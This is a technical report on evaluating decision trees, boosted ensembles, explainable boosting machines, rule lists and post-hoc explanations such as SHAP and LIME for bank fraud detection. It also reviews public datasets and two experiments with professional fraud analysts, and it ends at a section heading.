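Most published fraud results come from a few public datasets, and some of these are poor guides to the choice between a tree and an ensemble. The best known covers 284,807 European card payments over two days in September 2013, only 492 of them fraudulent (Hayat and Magnier, 2025, *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*). To protect privacy, its publishers replaced 28 of the 30 features with statistical blends of the originals. A tree fitted to this data might produce the rule "V14 below −5", which nobody can interpret, so the data can't show how useful a readable tree would be. Two days are also too short to show drift. A test set of 20 percent of the payments would contain about 98 frauds, so each one would change recall by about one percentage point.

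Hayat and Magnier found that many studies of this dataset also made a basic mistake with SMOTE, a technique that gives a model more frauds to learn from by blending pairs of similar real frauds into artificial ones. If researchers apply SMOTE before separating the training and test data, some test frauds are blends of training frauds, so the model has already seen near-copies of them. Hayat and Magnier made this mistake on purpose to show its effect, and a small neural network reached a recall of 99.9 percent. An ensemble can memorise near-copies more easily than a shallow tree can, so the mistake probably also exaggerates the gap between them.

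The IEEE-CIS dataset is much larger, with 590,540 payments and 20,663 frauds, but researchers often split it at random. *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) uses a random split that keeps the share of fraud equal in each part. A random split can put two payments made with the same stolen card on opposite sides, which raises a model's score if it recognises a card it has already seen. Results on this dataset also vary between papers by more than the gaps they report. LightGBM's AUC was 0.949 in *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* and 0.962 in *Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (2026), where XGBoost's was 0.932. If two boosting programs can differ by 0.03 on the same data, an AUC gap of 0.01 between a tree and an ensemble may depend on who prepared the features.

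Synthetic data can make fraud too easy to detect. On Sparkov, a set of simulated card payments, the boosted models in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) caught 99 percent of the fraudulent money by flagging 1 percent of payments. No bank comes close to that, and when every decent model scores near the maximum, you can't use the data to tell which is better. In PaySim, a simulator of mobile payments, the account balances reveal much of the fraud. BAF is a better test because it was generated from real account applications and keeps their changes over time, and the best recall on it in the RIFF study was only about 0.25. But it covers account opening, so a bank that wants to stop fraudulent transfers can't rely on it either.

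### A fair test on the bank's own data

Because published results transfer poorly, the bank has to run its own comparison. The comparison should simulate launching each model on a particular past date.

Suppose the date is 1 July, and nearly all victims report a fraud within two months. The bank can train both models on payments from January to March and choose their settings on April's payments. Both steps must use only the fraud reports that had arrived by 30 June. The bank leaves out May and June because many of the frauds in those months would still look like legitimate payments. It then tests the models on July's payments, waiting until the end of September to count the frauds. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) followed the same principle in *SR-Fraud*, where they replayed nine weeks of payments in order at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The model for each week could use only outcomes from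 at least two weeks earlier.

Missing labels are a harder problem than late ones. Tan and colleagues point out that a missed fraud eventually comes to light, but when a company blocks a payment, it never learns whether the payment would have been legitimate. The invented bank's analysts review its alerts, which helps, but they have never looked at the payments that the current system let through. If a new model flags an unreported fraud among those payments, the bank will count it as a false alert. If the current system consists of rules, this probably favours the tree, which is more likely than the ensemble to flag the same kinds of payments as the rules. To check, the bank could give analysts a sample of July's payments that only one of the two models would have flagged, without telling them which model flagged each one.

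Both models should get the same features, the same training data and a similar number of tuning attempts, with partial AUC up to a 1 percent false positive rate as the target. For the tree, this means trying different depths, leaf sizes and class weights, and perhaps RIFF or an optimal-tree program. If the bank's auditors would accept only a tree of depth 4 or an ensemble with monotonic constraints, the bank should apply those limits before measuring the gap.

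When a bank tries many settings, the one that scores best on April's payments probably does so partly by luck. Pande and Zeng measured this effect by simulation. From 385 combinations of rules, they chose the best one that met a minimum precision or recall on a validation sample, then checked whether it also met the minimum on new data. The chosen combination failed about 21 percent of the time with 1,500 validation cases, and 4.5 percent of the time with 150,000. When they required strong statistical evidence that a combination met the minimum, allowing for the number they had tried, no chosen combination failed, but with 1,500 cases they often found none that qualified. A bank choosing from thousands of nearly equal trees faces the same risk, and should not look at July's results until it has settled on one tree and one ensemble.

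A threshold that flagged 1 percent of legitimate payments in April might flag 1.3 percent in July because customers spend differently in summer. To compare how well the models rank payments, the bank can report July recall at a false positive rate of exactly 1 percent. It can also report the recall and false positive rate that April's thresholds would have produced in July. In *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026), the system regularly resets its threshold based on recent scores to keep false alarms within a set limit. This is easier with an ensemble than with a small tree, because a small tree has few distinct scores.

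### How certain is the gap?

Suppose that in July the tree catches 180 of the 1,000 frauds and the ensemble 250. To see how far chance could explain the difference, the bank can use a paired bootstrap. It draws 100,000 payments at random from July's, putting each one back, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates both models' recall at 1 percent on this sample and the difference between them. After repeating this a few thousand times, it takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences.

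The range depends on how many frauds both models catch. If both catch 150, the ensemble alone catches 100 and the tree alone catches 30, so the range is roughly 48 to 92 extra frauds, ignoring the small uncertainty in the thresholds. If the bank treated the two results as if they came from separate sets of payments, the range would be wider, about 34 to 106.

A merchant with only 50 frauds in its test and the same proportions would get a range from about −0.03 to 0.17 for the difference in recall. It couldn't tell whether the ensemble was better, and would need to combine several months of data. Larger tests can also leave doubt. Tan and colleagues compared their system, which is built on a language model, with a regularly retrained CatBoost on a test with 813 frauds. Their system's recall was 8.1 percentage points higher, and the bootstrap range excluded zero. Its F1, an average of precision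 and recall, was 3.8 points higher, but that range included zero.

The bootstrap assumes that payments are independent, but frauds often come in groups. In the eighth week of the Coinbase test, 206 of the 235 frauds belonged to a single attack, which made up a quarter of all the fraud in the nine weeks. A model's result that week would depend mostly on whether it recognised the attack. The bank should therefore resample whole customers, or whole attacks where it can identify them, instead of single payments.

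The bank should also repeat the whole test for several launch dates, such as 1 August and 1 September, and report the gap for each month. The ensemble might catch 70 more frauds than the tree in one month and 10 more in the next, and bootstrapping a single month won't show that variation.

These repeated tests also show how quickly each model loses accuracy as it ages. At Coinbase, periodically retraining CatBoost raised its recall by 4.1 percentage points compared with leaving it unchanged, about as much as LightGBM's lead over FIGS on the synthetic account data. How often a bank can update its model may therefore matter as much as which kind it chooses. If validators need six months to approve a new ensemble but six weeks to approve a new tree, the bank should test a six-month-old ensemble against a six-week-old tree.

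## Try models and combinations between a tree and an ensemble

A bank that has measured the gap between its tree and its ensemble can also consider other options. Several other kinds of model are easier to check than hundreds of boosted trees and can be more accurate than a shallow tree. The bank can also use a readable model and an opaque one together. It can run the same test on July's payments for any of these options, though each extra candidate makes it more likely that the best result is due to luck.

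### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) gives each feature its own curve, reads a number off each curve and adds the numbers up. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, started from an older kind of model that had only single-feature curves. People could read it, but it was much less accurate than models that let features interact, so they added a small number of terms for pairs of features. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first EBM software as part of a Microsoft package. For fraud, the formula is:

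log-odds of fraud = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a constant, x₁ might be the amount and x₂ the age of the account. The function f₁ gives points for each amount, and a reviewer can plot it as a curve. The pair term f₁₂ gives points for each combination of amount and account age, and a reviewer can view it as a heatmap.

The program learns the curves by boosting, but each small tree may use only one feature. It fits a tree to the residuals using only the amount, then one using only the account age, and so on, cycling through the features many times. According to InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the learning rate is so low that the order of the features doesn't matter. At the end, the program adds up each feature's trees to get a single curve for that feature. After that, according to WV View's *Interpretable Machine Learning with Explainable Boosting Machine*,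 the program no longer needs the trees. An EBM can therefore use thousands of trees in training without anyone having to read them.

In a lecture, Caruana (2020) described how the program adds pairs of features. It freezes the single-feature curves and calculates the errors that remain. A method called FAST then ranks the pairs by how well each would explain those errors. The user decides how many to keep, and the program boosts those in the same way. A bank with 20 features has 190 possible pairs and might keep ten.

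Suppose the invented bank's EBM flags a transfer of 1,800 euros. The whole calculation might look like this:

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Constant | −5.0 |
| New payee | +1.5 |
| Amount of 1,800 euros | +0.6 |
| Unfamiliar phone | +0.9 |
| New payee and unfamiliar phone together | +0.5 |
| All other terms | −0.2 |
| Total | −1.7 |

Log-odds of −1.7 mean a fraud probability of about 15 percent. If the customer had used a familiar phone, the phone might score −0.3 and the pair −0.1, and the probability would be about 3 percent. The three-leaf tree gave both payments the same score. The breakdown is the calculation the model used to produce the score, so the analyst doesn't need a post-hoc explanation that might be unfaithful to the model.

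Reviewers can also check the model one curve at a time. The curve for payment amount might be high for tiny payments, fall, and then rise again above 1,000 euros, a pattern that a monotonic constraint would rule out. If the curve also has an odd dip at 1,850 euros, where the bank has little data, an expert can flatten it by hand in InterpretML. In an ordinary boosted ensemble, the same dip could be spread over dozens of trees.

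An EBM can't discover that three features matter in combination, such as a new payee, an unfamiliar phone and a payment at night, although users can add a term for the combination themselves. Correlated features also make its curves harder to interpret. If the model contains both the amount and the amount divided by the customer's average payment, each curve shows only part of the effect, and a reviewer who looks at only one will underestimate it.

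A software upgrade can also change the curves, even when fraud patterns stay the same. Since February 2024, the software has by default smoothed the curves and no longer simply given every feature an equal turn. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, this can change their shape, so a bank should record which version it used and compare the plots before and after an upgrade.

Krishnamoorthy's audit-load measures count the conditions in a model, and EBMs can do very badly on them. On a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, the EBM had 12,593 conditions and XGBoost had 1,478, because every step in the EBM's curves counts as a condition. This probably overstates the work, since a reviewer can take in a curve at a glance, though a glance doesn't check each step. For a single prediction, the EBM averaged only 29 conditions, about a tenth as many as XGBoost.

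### What the fraud results for EBMs are worth

Most of the evidence about EBMs and fraud comes from the European card payments of September 2013, the dataset with 492 frauds. Nori and colleagues found AUCs of 0.975 for the EBM and 0.981 for XGBoost, both with default settings. LightGBM got only 0.685, which reflects its default settings more than the algorithm itself. In a later comparison by InterpretML, the EBM and XGBoost tied at 0.981. Logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, scored 0.979. A bank can't learn much about the value of curves or trees from a dataset on which such a simple model does about as well as XGBoost.

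Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, used the same data and reported an AUC of 0.983 for a tuned EBM, higher than four other models. They cut the 30 features to the 18 that the EBM ranked highest, then trained all five models on those 18:

| Model | Extra weight on fraud in tuning | AUC | Recall | Precision |
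|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | None | 0.983 | 0.763 | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression | 10 times | 0.979 | 0.806 | 0.765 |
| XGBoost | 10 times | 0.977 | 0.822 | 0.806 |
| Random forest | None | 0.976 | 0.761 | 0.942 |
| Decision tree (depth 5) | 10 times | 0.924 | 0.810 | 0.699 |

The EBM had the highest AUC, but three models caught more fraud, and the random forest had slightly better precision at nearly the same recall. Recall mostly followed the weights. The three models whose tuned settings counted each fraud ten times had recall above 0.80, and the other two were at 0.76. So the table mainly shows that the models operated at different thresholds.

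From the precision and recall, we estimate that the EBM would catch about 375 of the 492 frauds with 34 false alerts, and XGBoost would catch about 404 with 97. Both false positive rates are below 0.04 percent. The hypothetical bank accepts a rate of 1 percent, or about 2,800 false alerts on this data, and the results don't show which model would catch more fraud at that rate.

The lead in AUC is also fragile. The EBM's AUC was 0.982 with 16, 17, 19 or 20 features and 0.981 with all 30, and Fazel and colleagues chose 18 because it did best. They also used the EBM's ranking to choose the features, which may have put the other models at a disadvantage. They wrote that the EBM clearly outperformed the rest in an earlier round of tests, where its recall was 0.755 against 0.736 for XGBoost. The recall figures in that round all fit a test set of 110 frauds, which would mean the EBM caught two more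 frauds than XGBoost.

The dataset also can't show whether EBMs help analysts, because its features are disguised. For one fraud that the EBM caught, V14 contributed the most, so an analyst would know exactly how many points V14 added but not what the feature represents.

The best evidence from public administration is about unemployment, not fraud. In *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, Räz (2025) predicted long-term unemployment from more than a million Swiss records covering 2014 to 2019. The EBM did nearly as well as the best black-box models, and Räz concludes that Rudin is not entirely right to call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. The data are similar to what a welfare agency would have, and Amsterdam chose an EBM when it tested a model for screening welfare applications. But about 20 percent of the Swiss jobseekers became long-term unemployed,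 so the result may not carry over to fraud that affects one payment in a thousand.

For a bank with 20 or 30 features that its analysts understand, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) is probably the first alternative to try. It takes little extra work to fit, and if its recall at a 1 percent false positive rate is close to the ensemble's, the bank has no strong reason to use the ensemble.

### Short lists of weighted rules

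Some banks prefer rules to curves because their analysts and software already work with rules. RuleFit, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu published in 2008, combines rules into a score. It grows an ensemble of trees and turns their paths into candidate rules, often thousands. Each rule becomes a yes-or-no feature in a regression, which gives it a weight. The regression uses the lasso, a penalty on the size of the weights that pushes most of them to exactly zero. A payment's score is the sum of the weights of the remaining rules it matches.

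Each rule is easy to read, but the list as a whole can be confusing. In Krishnamoorthy's example from a dataset on crabs, two rules covered almost the same 38 animals, but one had a weight of −1.23 and the other +0.17. In a fraud model, "new payee and over 1,000 euros" might add 1.2 points while "new payee and over 950 euros" subtracts 0.2, and an analyst couldn't work out from either rule alone how the model scores large payments to new payees. Across five datasets, the average number of rules that applied to each case ranged from 7 to 19, and the highest number was 35.

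Krishnamoorthy designed the Residual Pattern Tree Ensemble, or RPTE, to avoid this. It works in three stages:

1. The program builds a limited set of simple patterns from the data, each using one or two variables.
2. It grows small trees one after another on the remaining errors, as boosting does. Once a tree has used a variable, no later tree may use it.
3. It throws away the values in the leaves and keeps only the structure of the trees. It then estimates all the weights again in a single lasso regression.

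Because of the second stage, if the first tree uses the amount, an auditor can find all the trees' conditions on the amount in that one tree. The third stage corrects a weakness of ordinary boosting, which never revises its early trees. Without the new weights, the average AUC was 0.022 lower. The design also allows at most ten trees, 12 leaves per tree and eight conditions per leaf, so the trees can't contain more than 960 conditions, and a bank can agree a limit with its auditors before training.

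Krishnamoorthy tested the models on 12 mostly clinical datasets. The table gives averages, with medians in brackets for the whole-model counts because a few datasets dominate the averages.

| Model | AUC | Conditions in the whole model | Conditions per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.853 | 13,597 (514) | 29 |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 1,773 (1,034) | 279 |
| RuleFit | 0.831 | 78 (68) | 78 |
| RPTE | 0.830 | 72 (37) | 30 |

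RPTE had 9 to 87 times fewer conditions than XGBoost, depending on the dataset. A reviewer taking ten seconds per condition could read the average RPTE model in 12 minutes. But RPTE's AUC was lower than XGBoost's on 11 of the 12 datasets and equal on the other. The EBM was the most accurate on average, though the tree ensembles did better on the largest dataset.

None of the 12 datasets concerns fraud, and in every one at least 20 percent of cases are positive. Restricting each variable to one tree could hurt performance more in fraud detection, where the amount may matter differently for a new payee than for a foreign merchant. Some of RPTE's conditions are also harder to read than their number suggests, because the program may subtract or multiply variables. One rule for heart disease subtracts an exercise-test measurement from a code for the type of chest pain. Leaving out these combinations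 lowered average AUC by 0.011, and a bank that has to explain its rules to customers should probably accept that loss.

Fraud results for models of this kind are scarce. On the synthetic account applications, FIGS, which also adds up a few small trees, came closer to LightGBM than the other readable models did. That is encouraging, but FIGS lets trees share variables, so the result doesn't show how much RPTE's restriction would reduce performance. Räz mentions earlier work on the Swiss data in which two versions of RuleFit did not significantly outperform logistic regression.

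### Extracting rules from a trained ensemble

A bank that already has an ensemble can try to reduce it to a small set of rules. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that searches all the trees for the best set, up to a maximum number of rules that the user chooses, say ten. It can use a complete path from a tree or shorten it, so "new payee, over 1,000 euros, unfamiliar phone, at night" could become "new payee, over 1,000 euros". It then gives each rule a new weight. RuleFit can drop rules but can't shorten them.

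In the household-income example, ten extracted rules explained 50 percent of the variation, compared with 55 percent for all 500 trees. Liu and colleagues also predicted how long 21,023 patients would stay in intensive care. A single tree explained 21 percent of the variation, an ensemble of 1,000 trees 32 percent, and ten extracted rules 31 percent. They presented the rules as a scorecard, on which a doctor adds or subtracts days for each rule that applies to a patient. Across all their datasets, ten rules typically explained about a tenth less variation than the full ensemble.

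These results are impressive, but the program predicts quantities, such as income or days, and is designed to be accurate on average over all cases. A fraud team cares about ranking the riskiest 1 percent. Ten rules could reproduce most of an ensemble's scores and still miss the unusual frauds that made the ensemble worth having. The bank can check this by adapting the method to yes-or-no outcomes and measuring recall at its own false positive rate. It should also try several numbers of rules. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, accuracy rose sharply up to 16 rules and barely improved after that.

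If the bank then replaces the ensemble with the ten rules, the rules make the decisions, and an auditor can read them to see exactly why the bank stopped a payment. If the bank keeps the ensemble and uses the rules only to explain it, they are a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin's objection applies in full.

### Dividing the payments between two models

Another approach is to let a readable model decide the cases it can handle and pass the rest to a black box. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) describes a method that starts with an existing black box and looks for rules, or a linear model, to replace it on part of the data. It defines transparency as the share of cases that the readable model decides. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) argues that this lets people measure the trade-off between accuracy and transparency. A bank could plot accuracy for each level of transparency and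 choose a point on the curve.

This definition of transparency can mislead when fraud is rare. Suppose the invented bank releases every payment to a known payee by rule and sends the rest to an ensemble. In its sample, 8,000 of 10,000 payments go to known payees, so the system is 80 percent transparent. Yet the ensemble raises every alert, so no suspended customer gets a reason from the readable rule. The rule also releases 20 of the 100 frauds, whether or not the ensemble would have flagged them. A fraud team would learn more from the share of alerts that a rule explains.

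### Rules and a score for cheque fraud

In the French cheque project that Nesvijevskaia and colleagues describe, rules raised the alerts and explained them, while an opaque score ranked them and added a few more. The bank, Banque Populaire Rives de Paris, was losing several million euros a year to cheque fraud. Its existing rules were not precise enough, and only three people knew exactly what they were. Its anti-fraud department could handle at most 30 alerts a day.

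The team began with more than 16 million cheques from October 2018 to September 2019 and reduced them to 343,609 deposits, of which 0.1 percent were fraudulent. They left out deposits too small to be worth investigating. They calculated 300 patterns for each deposit, reviewed them with the bank's experts and kept 130. This review probably helped readability as much as the choice of model did, because it ensured that every condition in a rule meant something to the people reading it.

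A program called Q-Finder then generated many overlapping rules from the first nine months of data. Together they caught most of the fraud but raised too many alerts, so the team searched for the combination with the best F-score, a measure that combines precision and recall, weighted here to favour recall. A black-box model that keeps learning as new cases arrive scored the rules' alerts and ranked them, so that analysts could start with the most suspicious. When the rules raised fewer alerts than the department could handle, the system could also flag deposits that matched no rule but had a very high score.

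On the last three months, precision was 5.6 percent, or about one fraud in every 18 alerts, and recall was 77.8 percent. At a fraud rate of 0.1 percent, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 1.3 percent. If deposits arrived evenly through the year, the system would have raised about 13 alerts a day, within the limit of 30.

The project's recall of 77.8 percent is far higher than any model achieved in the RIFF study at a similar false positive rate, but the results aren't comparable because the project covered only cheques, ignored small deposits and counted only frauds with a confirmed financial impact. It also gives no precision or recall for the bank's old rules, so we can't tell how much the new system improved on them. Charts of the frauds caught each month show that the team's rules caught most of the frauds that the score caught, and that using both caught more with few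 additional alerts. But the charts cover a full year, so they probably include the nine months of data that the team used to build the rules, and rules look better on the data used to build them.

The rule method came from Quinten, the consultancy where three of the authors worked, and a partner firm, Bleckwen, developed fraud software based on a black-box score. Combining rules with a score therefore suited both businesses. The bank's staffing limit and the need to justify each suspicion still support the design, but nobody independent has checked the results.

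The design also depends on an analyst having time to read the rule and look into the deposit, which is possible for cheques because customers accept a delay of several hours. For instant transfers, which leave little time for human review, the same project used an XGBoost score with a post-hoc explanation for each alert.

### Alerts that no rule explains

Combining the models creates a problem that neither has on its own. When a deposit scores high but matches no rule, the analyst gets an alert with no explanation. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues expect these alerts to take longer to investigate. They are likely to be among the most important, because a new type of fraud will show up there before anyone has a rule for it.

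Analysts under pressure may release these alerts too quickly. The bank would then record some new frauds as legitimate, and a score that keeps learning would gradually stop flagging them. The bank owes the customer the same reasons as anyone else, so it needs a post-hoc explanation for the cases where such an explanation is hardest to check. The French team mentioned adding one as a possible later improvement.

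A bank can limit the problem by capping the number of such alerts. If the invented bank capped them at a tenth of its 1,170 monthly alerts, its analysts would see about four a day and could review each one before suspending the payment. The bank should also track their share of all alerts over time. In the French design, a rising share is the signal to learn new rules from recent data. If the share stays high afterward, most detection depends on the score, and the bank should audit the system as it would an ensemble.

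Ranking alerts by score can also leave part of a decision unexplained, even when every alert matches a rule. In a full month, about 4,000 of the invented bank's payments would match "new payee and over 1,000 euros", and it can review only 1,170. If the bank uses the score to choose which ones to review, the rule explains why a payment was a candidate, but not why the bank suspended it and released about 2,830 others that matched the same rule. The case file should therefore record both the rule and the score, and the bank shouldn't tell an auditor that it based the decision on the rule alone.

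## Give reasons for a flagged transaction and test whether they help

A post-hoc explanation of an ensemble's alert is a different kind of reason from a path through a decision tree. In most experiments with analysts who handle alerts, such explanations didn't improve the analysts' decisions.

### A path and a list of features

For the transfer of 1,800 euros to a new payee, the shallow tree's path has two conditions. Nothing else affected the score, so an analyst can check the reason by looking at two fields.

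In a large ensemble, the paths for the same transfer can contain 3,000 conditions. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a tool that turns every path of a random forest (an ensemble that averages its trees instead of adding corrections) into a rule. The tool displays these rules beside feature attributions, which are numbers that show how far each feature pushed the score up or down, so users can look for contradictions. Many fraud tools use feature attributions because an analyst can read half a dozen of them in a few seconds.

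### Shapley values

The usual way to calculate attributions comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. For a fraud score, the players are the features, and the proceeds are the difference between this payment's score and the average score.

Suppose the ensemble has learned the fraud rates in the bank's sample. The average risk is 1 percent. It is 4 percent if we know only that the payee is new, 3 percent if we know only that the amount is over 1,000 euros, and 15 percent if we know both. The features have to account for a rise of 14 points. How much each one adds depends on which we reveal first, so the method averages over both orders:

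| Order | New payee adds | Large amount adds |
|---|---|---|
| Payee first | 3 points (1 to 4) | 11 points (4 to 15) |
| Amount first | 12 points (3 to 15) | 2 points (1 to 3) |
| Average | 7.5 points | 6.5 points |

For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = sum over every set S of other features of [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the expected score when we know only the features in S, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i. With two features, each order has a weight of one half.

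The two values add up to 14 points, but they don't show that the combination triggered the alert. The Shapley values would have been exactly the same if new payees alone had carried a risk of 8.5 percent and large amounts alone 7.5 percent. Small payments to new payees would then also deserve attention, but in the bank's sample only 1.25 percent of them are fraudulent. An analyst who sees "new payee +7.5, amount +6.5" can't tell which case applies. The tree's path does show the combination, because its rule requires both conditions.

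*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) partly solves this problem by extending the method to interactions between features. In the example, the payee alone accounts for 3 points, the amount alone for 2, and the combination for the other 9. This is a much better reason, but the bank has to choose which pairs to show, and the effects of combinations of three or more features are still split among the pairs.

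### TreeSHAP and LIME

The formula requires a score for every possible set of features, or about a million sets for 20 features. Lundberg and two colleagues introduced TreeSHAP in the same paper to avoid this for tree models. An ensemble's score is the sum of its trees' outputs, and its Shapley values are likewise the sums of each tree's Shapley values. TreeSHAP can therefore handle one tree at a time and follow its branches instead of trying every set. The result is exact, given a choice of how to treat unknown features. Lundberg and colleagues also showed that some earlier attribution methods for trees could lower a feature's importance when its true effect had increased, which Shapley values never do.

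For XGBoost, TreeSHAP normally works in log-odds. On that scale, the new payee gets about 2.4 and the amount about 1.5, so the payee's share of the total rises from 54 to 61 percent. The bank should tell analysts which scale the numbers use, or show only the order of the reasons.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which works on any model. LIME randomly alters copies of a payment and fits a simple model to the fraud model's scores for them, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The simple model's weights become the reasons. These reasons are approximate, and because the copies are random, two runs on the same payment can give different reasons unless the bank fixes the random seed.

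### Known faults

Every Shapley value depends on what the payment is compared with. The example above used the average of all past payments, but some tools use a single reference payment:

| Compared with | New payee | Large amount |
|---|---|---|
| All past payments | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| A small payment to a known payee | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| A small payment to a new payee | 0 | 13.75 |

All three rows are correct, but an analyst reading the last one would conclude that the new payee didn't matter. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compare eight versions of Shapley values that differ mainly in their reference point, and note that tabular data rarely offer a neutral one.

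Correlated features cause a related problem. Suppose the bank adds a feature for whether the payment is large compared with the customer's usual payments, and it always agrees with "over 1,000 euros". No score changes. But under the version of the method that accounts for correlations, the new payee's value rises from 7.5 to 9 points, and each amount feature gets 2.5, even if the ensemble never uses the second one. Varying each feature independently instead gives an unused feature zero, but the program then has to score payments that can't exist, such as one that is both very large and very small for the same customer.

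Different methods also give different reasons for the same transaction. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) used three methods to pick the six most important of 111 features for each payment. The choices of SHAP and TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models, overlapped by 53 percent, those of SHAP and LIME by 41 percent, and those of LIME and TreeInterpreter by only 23.5 percent. LIME used just 34 of the features across all the payments, and one of them appeared in 90 percent of its explanations, so analysts kept seeing the same reason. According to *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 percent of the data scientists interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their daily work.

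Some versions are also unstable. In the comparison by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the version that concentrated the reasons on the fewest features was also the most sensitive to small changes in the transaction. Two almost identical transfers could therefore get different reasons, which would be awkward if both customers complained.

Even a stable and faithful attribution explains only the score, which is also high for false alerts. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* found that SHAP patterns for false alerts closely resembled those for real fraud. The main features accounted for about the same share of the total attribution in both groups, 55 and 54 percent. Trees have the same limitation, since honest payments and frauds in the same leaf share the same path.

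### The first analyst experiment

Most studies of explanations use volunteers and simplified tasks. Jesus and his colleagues instead tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, using real payments to an online retailer and the retailer's own model, a kind of random forest. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, the company behind the RIFF study. The analysts accepted or declined 1,300 payments that were hard for the model to classify. For the first 200, they saw only the payment data. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the remaining 900, they saw the data, the score and the six main features according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, with 300 payments for each method.

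| Information shown | Accuracy (percent) | Recall (percent) | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0 | 35.9 | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Plus LIME | 58.6 | 27.0 | 50.3 |
| Plus TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 25.6 | 43.0 |
| Plus SHAP | 59.7 | 31.1 | 45.7 |

Jesus and colleagues concluded that analysts were more accurate with the explanations than with the score alone, though less accurate than with only the data. The improvement over the score alone wasn't statistically significant. The researchers raised the share of fraud in the sample to 50 percent, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The analysts were used to seeing much less fraud and accepted most payments, as the low recall shows. The results may therefore reflect the gap between the analysts' expectations and the artificial sample more than the usefulness of the explanations.

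### The second experiment and percent dollar regret

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same retailer and analysts but in a more realistic setting. The retailer's system scored payments from 0 to 1,000, approved those below 500, declined those above 617 and sent the rest to analysts. About 15 percent of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work. Analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague, and they reviewed 500 payments under each condition.

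The researchers added two placebo conditions, one where the "explanation" listed randomly chosen features and one where it listed irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

They also replaced accuracy with percent dollar regret, the share of the possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer. With their weights, the formula is:

regret = (3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of legitimate orders declined) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

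A legitimate order is counted as four times its value, once for the sale and three times for the customer's expected later purchases. Declining it costs 0.8 times its value, because the retailer has a 50 percent chance of losing the sale and a 10 percent chance of losing the later purchases. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value, which covers the refund, the lost goods, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

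Suppose an analyst reviews 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent, approves eight of the frauds and declines ten legitimate orders. The regret is (2,400 + 800) ÷ 34,000, or 9.4 percent. Approving everything would give a regret of 13.2 percent, but an accuracy of 85 percent, higher than the analysts achieved under any condition in the experiment:

| Information shown | Regret (percent) | Seconds per payment | Accuracy (percent) | Recall (percent) | Escalated (percent) |
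|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 5.9 |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 2.2 |
| Plus TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 3.2 |
| Plus TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 2.8 |
| Plus LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 2.6 |
| Plus random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 1.2 |
| Plus irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 1.6 |

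Showing reviewers only the model's score cut the average review time from 79 to 51 seconds and left regret almost unchanged. Adding TreeSHAP explanations raised the time to 67 seconds, and no explanation method significantly improved regret, accuracy or recall. Explanations made from random features did about as well as the real ones.

The times include a penalty of 600 seconds for each escalated payment, so the fall in escalations from 5.9 to 2.2 percent accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. TreeSHAP added 16 seconds, about six from more escalations and ten from longer reviews. One analyst carefully double-checked the explanations, which would explain some of the extra time.

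Explanations made the analysts more confident. They were sure of their decisions 24 percent of the time with the score alone and 36 percent with LIME, which had the highest regret. They rated the random and irrelevant explanations as poor information, but their decisions were no worse with them.

Each condition in the experiment included only about 75 frauds, so the fall in recall from 49 percent with the score to 38 percent with TreeSHAP amounts to about eight frauds and could be chance. The experiment is too small to rule out that explanations do moderate harm or a little good. The analysts also saw the conditions one after another, with TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by the end. The choice of weights matters less, because Amarasinghe and colleagues varied them in the version published in 2024 and reached the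 same conclusions.

### Later tests, and the missing one

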